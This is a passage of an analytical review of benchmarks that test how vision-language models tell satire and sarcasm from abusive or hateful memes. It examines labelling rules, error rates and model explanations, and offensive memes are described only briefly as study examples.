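When Sharshar and colleagues examined the outputs, they likewise found that Gemini 3 Pro often treated harmful jokes as benign humour. They also suggest that its safeguards lowered its scores by blocking some responses, but this can have made little difference, because only 18 of the 6,005 images produced a blocked or empty response. The researchers counted those as flagged, which could only have raised recall.

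On the Arabic images, GPT-5.2 detected 47 per cent of the explicit harm and 42 per cent of the implicit harm. It missed explicit harm nearly as often as implicit harm, so it probably has trouble reading the text or the dialect, whether or not it understands irony. Two thirds of these images are harmful, so labelling every image harmful would be 66.5 per cent accurate. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 70.2 per cent. *AHA-Memes* also found that zero-shot models often miss hateful Arabic memes.

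### Written jokes are a different test

GPT-5.2 did far better on text-only English jokes than on images. It caught 87.9 per cent of the implicit harm and, judging by the published figures, flagged about 8 per cent of the safe jokes. Because it caught more harm and raised fewer false alarms, flagging more readily can't explain the improvement.

The written set and the image set contain different jokes, so GPT-5.2's better results on the written set aren't enough to conclude that it understands cruel jokes but has trouble with pictures. The written jokes are mostly puns, "dad jokes" and other wordplay, many of them from public joke collections. Of the 3,701 English images, 3,550 are Reddit memes that Kasu, Rehman and colleagues (2025) gathered for *D-HUMOR*, a dataset of dark humour. The implicit harm in a pun may be easier to work out than the implicit harm in a meme, even for someone who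 can see the picture clearly.

The models also received different prompts. The prompt for written jokes covered anything "sensitive, offensive, inappropriate, or harmful" to anyone. The prompt for images listed hate, harassment, graphic violence, sexual content and several other kinds of harm, and specified that benign jokes without them are not harmful. A mildly rude joke is more likely to count as harmful under the prompt for written jokes.

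A matched comparison would use the same jokes as memes and as text. Researchers could replace each meme's picture with a careful written description, keep the caption and the prompt, and count how many of the previously missed memes the model then caught. If it caught few, the difficulty would lie more in the jokes or the labels than in the pictures.

### When a sensitive theme is enough

Sharshar and colleagues give two different rules for labeling jokes. They first describe a harmful joke as one that uses a sensitive theme, such as violence, racism, disability or religion, to demean or target a person, and all other jokes as safe. Their annotation guideline is much broader. Under it, a joke is harmful if it includes a sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar theme that could cause discomfort, and safe only if it is "strictly devoid" of such themes.

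Under the broader rule, much anti-racist satire would count as harmful. The meme of the white-supremacist marcher with his head stuck in a railing has a racial theme and could make people uncomfortable. The curry house poster mentions a religious festival and hints at hostility to immigrants. The rule doesn't distinguish between memes that attack prejudice and memes that express it. Satire could also count as harmful under the narrower rule, which has no exception for memes that target people who promote hate. The railing meme uses racism to ridicule a person, so a literal-minded annotator could call it harmful under both rules.

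Some memes are neither harmful nor safe under the broader rule. A gentle joke about a vicar who loses his glasses is unlikely to cause discomfort, so it does not count as harmful, but it has a religious theme, and safe memes must have none.

The examples that Sharshar and colleagues publish suggest that annotators used the broader rule at least sometimes. One joke labelled as explicitly harmful is a pun about a penis having its ups and downs, which demeans nobody. The annotators said the innuendo made it unsuitable for a general audience. GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo but labelled the joke harmless because it attacked no one. That counted as a missed harmful joke, although the model's label differed from the annotators' only because it applied a narrower rule.

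Another example combines the two kinds of error. A joke says that someone who crosses human DNA with goat DNA gets thrown out of the zoo. GPT-5.2 interpreted it as wordplay about genetics and missed the reference to bestiality, but a moderator looking for abuse would probably leave the joke up. GPT-5.2 missed 50 per cent of the implicit harm among the English memes, and those misses could include many jokes like these as well as abusive ones. Nobody can tell how many, because the dataset doesn't record whether a harmful joke is about race, sex, violence or something else.

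The rule also affects what the 14 per cent false positive rate means. If the annotators followed it strictly, the safe images contain no satire about racism or religion, because any such satire is in the harmful class. GPT-5.2's false alarms would then all be on memes about subjects like homework and office lunches. The rate would not include its mistakes on satire, and each anti-racist meme it flagged would be scored as correct.

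The seven annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 for harmful against safe images. But it is easier to agree that a meme mentions race than on which side it supports, so this figure is weak evidence that they agreed about satire. All seven were native Arabic speakers, and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa. Given the differences that Bui and colleagues found between countries, American annotators might have labelled some of the English memes differently.

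### Dark humour as a label

In Kasu and colleagues' study, three computer science students labelled 4,379 Reddit memes for whether they contained dark humour, rather than whether they were harmful. Dark humour meant humour about subjects that people usually consider insensitive to joke about. For each dark meme, the students also recorded the target and rated its intensity as mild, moderate or severe. They agreed moderately well on whether a meme was dark, with an overall kappa of 0.70, though individual pairs ranged from 0.59 to 0.86.

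The researchers treat sarcasm, cynicism, satire and irony as part of dark humour. This fits how these styles mix in real memes, but it puts satire about racism in the same class as racist jokes. The target label doesn't separate them, since it can name a topic as well as a group. Annotators could reasonably give "race/ethnicity" as the target of both the railing meme and a joke that compares Black people to animals. The intensity label doesn't separate them either, because it measures how explicit or extreme a joke is, and satire attacking racists can be more extreme than a subtle insult to their victims.

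D-HUMOR therefore tests whether models recognise dark humour, and even that proved difficult. Of the 876 test memes, 397 are dark, so a model that always answered "no" would be 54.7 per cent accurate. A small Qwen2.5 model scored 64.3 per cent zero-shot. BERT, trained on the dataset and given only the words in each meme, reached 70.1 per cent.

The researchers' own system reached 75.0 per cent. It prompted Qwen to explain each meme, then to imagine being the meme's author and correct the explanation. A trained network combined the corrected explanation with the meme's picture and words. Without the explanation, the system's weighted F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.67, roughly BERT's score on the words alone.

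LLaVA-1.6 scored 45.3 per cent, exactly the share of dark memes in the test, and its other scores also match those of a program that answers "yes" to everything. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, which called every English image safe in *Harm or Humor*, where most of the images came from D-HUMOR. Because models from this series gave all these memes the same answer in each study, "dark" in the first and "safe" in the second, neither result shows how they understand the jokes.

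In July 2026, Liang and colleagues published D-HUMOR results for more recent models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons at length before it answers, scored highest at 66.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored 61.5 per cent, and the version of Qwen3-VL-8B without this reasoning scored 49.4 per cent. Extended reasoning seems to help on D-HUMOR, but it lowered the same model's score on several other humour tests. On one that involves filling in missing words about memes, its accuracy fell from 49.8 to 37.7 per cent.

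The size of the gain on D-HUMOR should also be treated with caution. Apparently the same small Qwen2.5 model scored 64.3 per cent in Kasu and colleagues' test but 47.4 per cent in Liang and colleagues' test, although Liang and colleagues say they kept the original prompts. If details of the set-up can change a model's score by 17 points, a 17-point difference between two models is weaker evidence than it looks.

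### Larger models on harmful memes

Kasu and colleagues tested only small open models, and most of the models Liang and colleagues added were also open. Sharma and Patil tested four of the strongest models available in April 2026 on the 354 test memes of HarMeme, the COVID-19 dataset that counts satire as a possible form of harm. They gave each model the meme's image, its text and a one-sentence definition of harmful content, and asked it to answer 1 or 0.

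When a model only labels each meme harmful or harmless, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful memes it flags and the share of harmless memes it passes. The test set has 124 harmful memes and 230 harmless ones, so we can calculate both shares from accuracy and AUROC.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 74% | 19% |
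| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 31% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 25% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 19% | 15% |
| Flag nothing | 65.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only a few points more than a program that flags nothing, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, scored less. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 74 per cent of the 124 harmful memes, more than twice as many as any of the others. Because the sample is small, that figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, but this is not enough to explain the difference.

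Sharma and Patil conclude that even very capable general models don't fully solve the problem without training for it. The scores support this conclusion for reproducing HarMeme's labels, but they are weaker evidence that the models miss abuse. Most of HarMeme's harmful memes are only "partially harmful", and some may simply mock a politician or a news channel. The prompt didn't specify that such mockery counts as harmful, or that satire can, so a model that answered 0 for a joke about a president without a mask may have interpreted the joke correctly.

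Detectors trained on HarMeme can learn its rules from the examples. Sharma and Patil's own detector reached 88.0 per cent. BERT, which reads only the words, reached 75.8 per cent, a higher score than three of the four large models, though it is very unlikely to understand satire better than GPT-5.5. Giving the large models HarMeme's full guidelines would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the rules. Models released since April 2026 may also do better.

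### Sarcasm and hate on separate images

To measure whether a model confuses sarcasm with hate, researchers need to know both whether a meme is sarcastic and whether it is hateful. *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, covers sarcasm and hate but doesn't provide both labels for the same meme. It combines 6,626 memes from existing datasets for five tasks: hatefulness, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and harmfulness. The 2,000 memes for hatefulness come from Hateful Memes, and the 1,820 for sarcasm are pictures with text from Twitter. The model answers one yes-or-no question about each meme, such as "is this meme hateful?"

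GPT-4o correctly classified 71.7 per cent of the memes in the hate task and 78.8 per cent of those in the sarcasm task. These scores don't show how many, if any, of the memes it wrongly labelled hateful were sarcastic, because nobody labelled the memes in the hate task for sarcasm or those in the sarcasm task for hate.

GPT-4o-mini was right about only 57.5 per cent of the sarcasm memes, half of which are sarcastic, so it did little better than guessing. Yet it scored 70.5 per cent on hate, almost as much as GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that a hate detector has little need to recognise sarcasm, because most of the harmless memes in Hateful Memes are confounders with the hostile idea removed, and a model can classify those correctly without understanding irony. The two models' hate scores might be much further apart on a set full of satire.

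Models with the same accuracy at detecting hate also made different kinds of error. GPT-4o and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, were both 71.7 per cent accurate, but GPT-4V had a macro-F1 of 71.3 and GPT-4o had 69.0. Combined with the numbers of hateful and harmless memes, these figures imply that GPT-4V caught about 80 per cent of the hateful memes and flagged 33 per cent of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o caught 56 per cent and flagged 19 per cent.

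Lin and colleagues present all five tasks as tests of whether models recognise abuse, and average the results into one score. A model that misses the sarcasm in a complaint about the weather therefore gets a lower safety score. The researchers reason that sarcasm often hides an insult. This is true of some memes, but models doing the sarcasm task don't have to identify whether there is an insult or whom it is aimed at.

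Two examples come closer to the boundary between irony and abuse. In one, GPT-4V passed a meme that put a caption about an expensive gas bill over a picture of Adolf Hitler. It excused the meme as playful irony about household costs without identifying Hitler, and so missed that his picture made the caption a joke about mass murder.

In the other example, GPT-4V flagged a meme in which a man who has been let into a country expects it to change to suit his beliefs. The official label is "non-hateful", and Lin and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards flagging content about Muslims. GPT-4V's explanation was that the meme stereotypes immigrants as ungrateful, which is defensible, so the label may be wrong.

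MemeCF, Sharma and Patil's newer benchmark, can't measure confusion between sarcasm and hate either. Another weakness is that GPT-5.5 produced its labels. Three other models then judged the labels, and the researchers kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.9 before checking the remaining memes by hand. This filtering probably removed many of the ironic memes that models find hardest. In one published example, sarcasm counts as evidence of harm. A joke about drinking "responsibly" is labelled harmful because the quotation marks and a character's gesture show that the word is sarcastic.

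### Sarcasm labels from hashtags

The sarcasm memes in GOAT-Bench come from a Twitter dataset that Cai, Cai and Wan (2019) introduced in *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection in Twitter with Hierarchical Fusion Model*. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2024), tweets in such datasets are labeled sarcastic if they have a hashtag such as #sarcasm and not sarcastic otherwise. This method takes little effort, and the hashtag shows the author's intent, which is usually missing from a meme. But many people are sarcastic without adding a hashtag, and the method labels their tweets as not sarcastic.

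*MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports signs that detectors were exploiting the labels. A typical sarcastic tweet in the dataset says "I love the traffic in this city so much" beside a photograph of a traffic jam. A program that reads only the words should struggle to detect the sarcasm, yet RoBERTa, a text-only model, reached an F1 of 92.5 out of 100. The best earlier detector that used both words and pictures reached 84.1.

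The tweets' text contained clues that had little to do with sarcasm. Sarcastic tweets had more hashtags on average than the others, and about 81 per cent of the emoji in the dataset appeared in only one of the two classes. Qin and colleagues removed the hashtags and emoji and had people recheck all 14,075 tweets labelled as not sarcastic. Going by the class counts, 1,091 of these, or 8 per cent, moved to the sarcastic class. On the corrected dataset, RoBERTa's F1 fell to 76.2.

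The tweets already labelled sarcastic were not rechecked, and removing their hashtags may have created a new problem. Like the winking smiley in Poe's law, #sarcasm is most useful when readers might otherwise take a remark seriously. If someone posts a photograph of a restaurant meal that looks fine with the words "Great dinner #sarcasm", only the hashtag shows the sarcasm. Once it is removed, the tweet is still labelled "sarcastic", but nothing in it supports that label.

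Hashtags are an even less reliable guide to abuse. They record what an author claims to be doing, so a racist meme tagged #sarcasm gets the same label as one that mocks racists. Lin and colleagues reduced the risk of wrong labels by having a linguist recheck the data and keeping only the memes where the new label matched the original. This also discarded every meme whose meaning was disputed, and those are the memes in which satire and abuse are most likely to be confused.

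*MMSD3.0* (2025) replaced hashtags with human judgement. Two graduate students labelled each sample, looking up background information when needed, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Their sarcasm labels are probably much more reliable than hashtags. However, the annotators excluded anything violent, pornographic or otherwise harmful, so the dataset should contain no memes that express contempt for refugees through mock praise.

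## What models say when they misjudge a meme

Error rates show how often a model misjudges memes, but not why. Vision-language models can explain their answers in words, so researchers can read the explanations for wrong verdicts and sort the failures into types.

Suppose a meme pairs a photograph of refugees queuing outside a benefits office with the caption "Our hardest workers". The meme is abusive, but a model labels it harmless. The table lists four possible causes of this error and the kind of explanation from the model that would point to each.

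| Cause | What the model might write | What might correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the image or text | "People are queuing outside a factory." | A sharper image or better text recognition |
| Missing background knowledge | "People are queuing outside a public building." | Information about the building and the stereotype |
| Missing the irony | "The caption praises refugees for working hard." | Help with recognising sarcasm |
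| Judging the joke differently | "The caption pokes fun at refugees for not working, but it is light-hearted." | A clearer rule, or a second look at the label |

A model that calls the caption light-hearted has recognised the joke. More knowledge or better image recognition wouldn't change its verdict, because it applies a different definition of abuse from the annotators'. False alarms can have the same four causes. A model might flag the railing meme because it interprets "master race" as sincere, or because it recognises that the meme ridicules racists but classes all ridicule as abuse.

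### Attacks that Gemini took for humour

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have understood many of the Arabic memes it misjudged in *AHA-Memes*. Three native Arabic speakers labelled the benchmark's 5,000 memes, which came from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter. To include enough hateful memes, the researchers first used another AI model to find likely ones among about 71,000 memes. The benchmark may therefore underrepresent hateful memes that this other model missed.

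The annotators labelled 1,850 of the memes hateful, using a definition close to the one in Hateful Memes, with the same exception for groups that promote hate. They then gave each hateful meme one or more attack types, such as mocking, incitement, dehumanisation or slurs, and labelled each of the others "humour", "sarcasm" or "other". A joke that belittles a protected group counts as mocking, while sarcasm has to be about general behaviour or institutions, such as bureaucracy or inflation. The annotators therefore had to decide whom a joke attacked before labelling its style.

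The annotators agreed very well on whether a meme was hateful (kappa 0.91), but less well on the type of attack (0.75) and the type of harmless meme (0.67), so they found it harder to tell humour from sarcasm than to tell either from hate. Their labels don't always match the written definition, though. The published examples of hateful mocking include a meme about feminists, whom the researchers describe as an ideological or social movement, and one about a girl involved in a viral incident. A model that applied the definition strictly could have labelled both as not hateful.

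The test set has 1,000 memes, of which 337 are hateful. The table shows the results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, before and after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training memes. The last column is calculated from each model's accuracy and recall.

| Model | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 46% | 6% |
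| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 66% | 13% |

Without fine-tuning, all three models missed more than half of the hateful memes and raised few false alarms. Fine-tuning doubled Qwen's recall but tripled its false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption applied earlier to *Harm or Humor*, flagging 13 per cent of the harmless memes would have raised Qwen's recall to about 56 per cent even if it had become no better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. Most of its improvement in recall may therefore come from flagging more memes overall.

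To find out why Gemini misjudged memes, the researchers asked it to reason in Arabic before answering and then examined its errors. Gemini had recognised the meme templates and read the dialect correctly, but it mistook implicit attacks on women, religions and sects for humour or satire and did not flag them. Its false alarms were offensive jokes in dialect that the annotators had allowed. The researchers conclude that judging implicit hate is the hardest part of the task, harder than reading the picture and the words.

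Gemini passed these memes although its prompt classed slurs, calls for violence and dehumanising comparisons as hateful "even when framed as a joke". The models' definition of hate did differ from the annotators'. It added political and social groups to the protected characteristics and left out the exception for groups that promote hate. Those changes could cause false alarms on political satire, but they can't explain why Gemini passed attacks on women or religions.

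A separate test supports the idea that Gemini recognised ridicule without treating it as hate. When the researchers asked it to choose labels from the list of types, it applied "mocking" to 465 of the 1,000 memes. The prompt listed mocking as a hateful type and defined it as ridiculing or belittling a target group. Yet when they asked only whether each meme was hateful, Gemini flagged about 197. At least 268 memes were labelled "mocking" in one test but not flagged as hateful in the other. Some of these may have mocked people such as politicians, who are not a protected group, so not all of these answers are necessarily mistakes.

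The "humour" label is weaker evidence because the annotators, unlike the models, could not combine it with a hateful type. GPT-5 applied it to 878 memes and the annotators to 332, so GPT-5 must have applied it to at least 215 of the hateful memes. But a model that recognised a cruel joke as both humorous and mocking would appear to be overusing "humour".

The researchers also found more errors on memes with longer texts, which they suggest require more context and inference. GPT-5 misjudged 24 per cent of memes with 21 to 60 characters and 30 per cent of those with more than 120. However, the hateful memes in the test set have longer texts on average and are the ones GPT-5 usually gets wrong, so length could matter less than it seems.

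*AHA-Memes* doesn't report how many errors the researchers read or how many fit each description, and they read explanations from only one model. Their account of Gemini's mistakes is plausible, and the "mocking" labels support it, but it doesn't show what share of the misses came from a difference in judgement.

### Misreadings and missing knowledge

Smaller, older models make more basic mistakes. The researchers behind *Beyond Accuracy* tested LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 memes from Hateful Memes, half of them hateful. Each model gave a label and a brief reason, once without examples and once after seeing three labelled memes. They caught between 32 and 57 per cent of the hateful memes. The researchers then read the reasons and described five types of failure:

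- misinterpreting the context
- reacting to sensitive words
- missing coded or subtle hate
- giving the right label for the wrong reason
- changing the verdict when the prompt changes

These types describe what a failure looks like, and failures of the same type can have different causes. For instance, all four models failed to flag a meme that mocks a child with cancer, which the researchers attributed to a lack of real-world knowledge. LLaVA described a harmless joke about the man in the picture, so it seems to have missed that the joke was about someone else. Qwen2 identified the joke as being about a child's appearance. It may have missed the child's illness, or it may have detected the illness and still classed the joke as harmless. Claude 3 Haiku described a humorous comment on a common social situation, which is too vague to indicate a cause.

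According to the researchers, Qwen2 missed the irony of the meme about a family trip in Mexico, whose picture shows a distressed migrant family. Claude 3 Haiku described only a family trip, so it probably did interpret the caption literally. But Qwen2 identified a border patrol agent with people who were probably immigrants, and wrote that the meme used the phrase "in a humorous or ironic way". It then concluded that nothing in the meme was offensive. Qwen2 may well have detected the irony and treated it as an excuse, as Gemini did with the Arabic memes.

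When a system misreads a meme, it can also appear to be excusing it. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 meme in which a man holds a bottle of bleach. The caption says that it is time for someone's medicine and that the product kills the virus. Thyme, a system that can zoom in on parts of an image, mistook the bleach for cough drops and labelled the meme a "benign political joke". Anyone who read only that conclusion might think the system had understood that the joke was dangerous and excused it.

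It is uncertain whether the mistake about the bottle caused the wrong verdict, although it seems the obvious cause. Wang and colleagues' own system flagged the same meme as harmful, and its published explanation doesn't mention bleach either, only a political figure and "a product". A model could apparently reach the right verdict from the caption without identifying what was in the bottle.

*Beyond Accuracy* attributes false alarms in large part to sensitive words. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish". LLaVA described the text as derogatory towards someone's religion, and Claude described it as stereotypical and offensive. The researchers conclude that the word itself triggered both verdicts. This is a reasonable guess, but they could have tested it by replacing "Jewish" with "Danish" and checking whether the models still flagged the meme.

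The results of sorting errors by hand also depend on who does the sorting. The researchers knew that most of the verdicts they were reading were wrong, which can make even a sensible explanation look faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* doesn't report how many errors fell into each type or whether two people sorting them separately would have agreed. Bhaskar and colleagues used software to group FBHM's errors, which reduced the risk of choosing only striking examples, but people still had to interpret the groups.

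A fairer procedure would mix explanations for right and wrong verdicts, and hide the verdicts and official labels from the people sorting the explanations. If two people sorted every explanation independently, researchers could calculate a kappa for the causes as well as the labels.

### Right labels with no sign of understanding

A model can reach the correct verdict on a meme for bad reasons, so reading only its wrong verdicts can make it look more capable than it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its explanation cited a neutral phrase about white people from the meme's template as the problem and left out the words that made the meme racist, "is this a shooting range". LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that isn't in the meme, "the most dangerous people on the planet".

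*SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) presents two detectors that show some of their intermediate steps. Both classify memes as explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or harmless. One first generates a description of the picture, while the other first generates questions about the meme and answers them.

The describing detector correctly labelled a sarcastic meme as implicit hate. The meme is a picture of a smiling man, captioned with a question about why Black people have white teeth and whether this is unnatural. The detector's description includes the man's race and his suit and tie, but not the question, the sarcasm or the insult. The detector also receives the meme's text when it chooses a label, so the question may still have influenced its choice. It may equally have chosen the label because of the mention of Black people.

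Its errors make the second possibility more likely. It labelled a respectful tribute to Anne Frank as hateful, which Nandi and colleagues attribute to the many hateful memes about her in the training data. On their main test set, it correctly labelled only 32 per cent of the harmless memes. A detector that flags about two thirds of harmless memes will label many sarcastic attacks as hateful whether or not it detects the sarcasm.

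The question-and-answer detector gives more detail to check. For a meme comparing Muslim women to ninjas, its answers identified the target and explained that the joke relied on the similarity between a burqa and a ninja's clothes. This is better evidence that it had recognised the mockery. But Nandi and colleagues had trained it on questions and answers written for similar memes, so it could have learned to produce suitable answers for memes about Muslims without working out each joke.

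In another case the detector's answers contradicted each other. It described a meme as urging people to punch Nazis, but gave the target as Black people and the reason for targeting them as "For being a Nazi". Its next answer was that the meme contained no explicit hate, yet it then labelled the meme explicit hate. Nandi and colleagues count that label as wrong, but their account is unclear because they name the meme's real target as Jewish people in one place and Black people in another.

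*SAFE-MEME* includes a simpler check that doesn't depend on explanations. Nandi and colleagues put an explicitly hateful, an implicitly hateful and a harmless caption on the same image. GPT-4o labelled all three correctly, while the open model MiniGPT-4 labelled them all as explicit hate. If they had tested only the explicitly hateful caption, MiniGPT-4 would have appeared to understand the image.

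### Whether a stated reason caused the verdict

This sorting assumes that a model's explanation reflects how it reached its verdict. That can't be literally true in *Beyond Accuracy*, because the prompt asked for the label first and the reason second. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reason can't have influenced the label. The prompt also included a sample answer, with the label "non-hateful" and the reason that the meme "contains no offensive content and appears neutral". The models may have copied some of their bland justifications from this sample.

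The prompt can change both a model's verdict and the reason it gives. Without the three labelled examples, LLaVA flagged a Holocaust joke and cited the Nazi soldiers in the photograph. With the examples, it did not flag the same meme, which it described as "a black and white photo of people". One sentence in *Beyond Accuracy* describes the opposite change, but the printed outputs and the researchers' analysis both show that the examples led the model to stop flagging the meme.

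LLaVA's first explanation shows that the model could recognise Nazi soldiers, although the second, read alone, would suggest that it couldn't. The researchers think the examples, which included no historical imagery of this kind, stopped it from using this ability. This was only one meme, though, and examples did not make the models more lenient in general. With the examples, GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 51 to 57 per cent, while Qwen2's fell from 34 to 32 per cent.

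If a model is asked for its reason before its verdict, the reason can at least affect the verdict. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *ExPO-HM* that these explanations often fail to identify a meme's target or the rule it breaks, and they argue that this misleads the final decision. For example, a model that took the queue meme as a jibe at lazy office staff might allow it because office staff are not a protected group.

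The researchers measure how firmly an explanation settles the verdict using "conditional decision entropy", which is also part of their method for training a detector. After the model writes an explanation, they calculate how uncertain the model is about the answer. If p is the probability that it will answer "yes", the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. They average the result over 16 explanations for each meme.

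A low entropy means the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer after writing the explanation. The explanation may still be false, and it may not be the reason for the low entropy, which might have been just as low before the model wrote anything. Comparing the entropy with and without the explanation would show more about whether the explanation mattered.

Wang and colleagues tested how accurate explanations from several models and methods were on four datasets: HarMeme, Harm-P, PrideMM and MAMI (memes labelled for misogyny). One AI model split each explanation into small factual statements about the image, and another checked every statement against the image.

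With a simple prompt, 73 to 81 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's statements passed the check, depending on the dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on all four datasets. More accurate verdicts did not always come with more accurate descriptions. On HarMeme, Thyme raised the smaller model's accuracy from 66 to 79 per cent, but the share of its statements that passed the check fell from 73 to 71 per cent.

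The check can penalise correct background knowledge. In one explanation, a model identified a character from the television comedy *Red Dwarf* and named Chris Barrie as the actor. Wang and colleagues count the actor's name as a hallucination because it doesn't appear in the image, although Barrie did play the part. A model could therefore lose marks for including the kind of outside information it often needs to recognise satire.

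They also examined how models interpreted facts they had described correctly. A judging model read each explanation without seeing the meme and assumed the description was accurate. For harmful memes that a model had judged harmless, the judge looked for explanations that described clearly harmful content but excused it as "just a joke" or similar. The excuse counted as an error only if no reasonable reader could accept it.

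With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the judge found such an excuse in about 1 per cent of the relevant explanations on HarMeme, 9 per cent on PrideMM and 17.5 per cent on MAMI. These figures leave out explanations that never mention the harmful element. They also leave out excuses that some readers would accept, so they don't measure how often models excuse subtle abuse like that in the Arabic memes.

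Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it. Their measure doesn't support such a general claim, because the judge was told not to count harm that a model simply failed to notice. The larger Qwen3 model shows the opposite pattern on MAMI, where the judge found invented harm in only 4 per cent of the relevant explanations.

Some of the "invented" harm may reflect a disagreement over what counts as harmful. In one example, a model flagged a harmless meme showing a public figure in clown make-up, with a caption about being stupid, on the grounds that it could mock the person and cause distress. Wang and colleagues treat this as an unsupported interpretation. But their prompt had defined a harmful meme as one with the "potential to cause distress", for example through mockery, so the model flagged ordinary political ridicule because it applied that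 definition.

The judge also checked whether models that correctly flagged a harmful meme did so for the right reason. On PrideMM, the larger Qwen3 model failed this check in a third of cases. For example, annotators might label a meme attacking "transphobes" as hateful but supportive of the LGBTQ+ movement, while the model flags it as an attack on LGBTQ+ people. The model would then have correctly flagged the meme while misreading whose side it was on. However, some of the failures may arise because the reference labels record a meme's stance, while the judge was instructed to check whom it targeted.

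Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to inspect parts of an image when doing so made its description more accurate. On Harm-P's memes about US politics, the share of supported statements rose from 76 to 97 per cent. The overall interpretation score barely changed, from 76.6 to 76.8, where 100 means the judge found none of the errors it checked for. This suggests that a model can describe political memes almost perfectly and still misjudge what makes them harmful or harmless. On MAMI, however, the interpretation score rose from 75.9 to 86.0, so description and interpretation may be more closely linked for some kinds of meme.

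The scores may exaggerate how much the model's descriptions improved, because training rewarded the model for passing the same kind of automated check that the researchers used for scoring. The model could have learned to pass by making fewer or safer statements. Training also rewarded correct labels, so the rise in the model's accuracy on Harm-P, from 57 to 65 per cent, doesn't show that better descriptions led to better verdicts.

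None of these checks can establish why a model reached a verdict, because an explanation can be accurate and still have played no part in the decision. A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the verdict changes. For instance, researchers could add to Thyme's prompt that the bottle contains bleach. If it still classified the meme as a benign political joke, the misreading would not be enough to explain the error. For the Arabic memes, they could prompt Gemini to identify whom each missed meme belittles before it judges whether the meme is hateful. If it named the right group and still classified the meme as not hateful, the disagreement would be about what counts as hate.

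## Attempts to reduce the confusion

Clearer rules might have improved Gemini's results on the Arabic memes that it seems to have interpreted correctly but wrongly let through. Other models misinterpret the picture or fail to detect the irony, and researchers have tried to correct this with extra training, examples of similar memes and changes to a model's internal calculations.

A remedy reduces the confusion between satire and abuse only if it makes one error, missing abuse or flagging satire, less common without making the other more common. Most tests of these remedies report a single overall score, which can rise while false alarms increase.

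### Written rules in the prompt

Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read as You See*, built a system called U-CoT+, which gives a model detailed guidelines and requires no training. It works in three steps:

1. A small vision-language model answers separate questions about the image, such as the race, gender or disability of the people in it and whether any of them is famous. Models trained to be cautious often describe just "a person", leaving out the details on which an insult depends.
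2. A text-only language model combines the answers into a written description of the meme.
3. The text-only model reasons through the guidelines step by step and labels the meme.

Most of the guidelines instruct the model not to assume that a meme is playful or humorous, because Pan and colleagues found that models tend to interpret memes charitably. For some datasets, the first step includes the same instruction, so the description may leave out the humour too. The instruction should help with the abusive meme that calls refugees in a benefits queue "our hardest workers". But it could cause a mistake on the railing meme, because the final model never sees the picture and would have to work out from a flat description that the joke is on the marcher with his head stuck.

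The largest improvement was on HarMeme, the COVID-19 dataset. With Qwen2.5-14B as the final model, adding the guidelines raised macro-F1 from 51.5 to 82.0. Judging by the published scores, the model caught 77 per cent of harmful memes, up from 27, and flagged 13 per cent of harmless ones, down from 23. A lower threshold for flagging memes can't explain this, since both kinds of error became rarer.

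The HarMeme guidelines count critical satire, mockery and exaggerated caricature as harmful when they damage a politician's reputation. They list typical attacks on Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and allow jokes about the virus that involve no politician or celebrity. Pan and colleagues wrote their guidelines after studying each dataset's definitions and some of its memes. They acknowledge that HarMeme's labels are biased towards marking memes that damage Trump's image as harmful.

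These rules draw the line between harmful and harmless memes where HarMeme's annotators drew it. The model can classify a joke about a president without a mask as satire, label it harmful and be marked correct, so it no longer has to distinguish satire from abuse. The Hateful Memes guidelines focus on protected groups, so under them the same model should label the same joke as not hateful. A platform with a clear policy on satire could use a model to apply it in this way, but someone still has to decide what the policy should be.

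The result also helps explain why large commercial models scored poorly on HarMeme. With the full guidelines, the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B reached 83.6 per cent accuracy, higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with a one-sentence definition of harm, though the two tests also differed in other ways. The guidelines helped less on datasets whose labels are closer to what a model classifies as hate by default, raising macro-F1 from 70.0 to 72.4 on Hateful Memes and from 66.5 to 71.4 on PrideMM.

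The guidelines had different effects in two of the published examples. In one, they improved the model's interpretation of the meme. Without them, the model interpreted a reference to a plane, in a meme about a Middle Eastern person, as a remark about owning one. With them, it identified an allusion to the September 11 attacks. In the other example, the model's interpretation seems to have stayed much the same, but the guidelines led it to apply a stricter standard. Without them, it identified that a political meme might offend people but classified it as common satire. With them, it flagged the meme for misinformation, stereotyping and personal attack.

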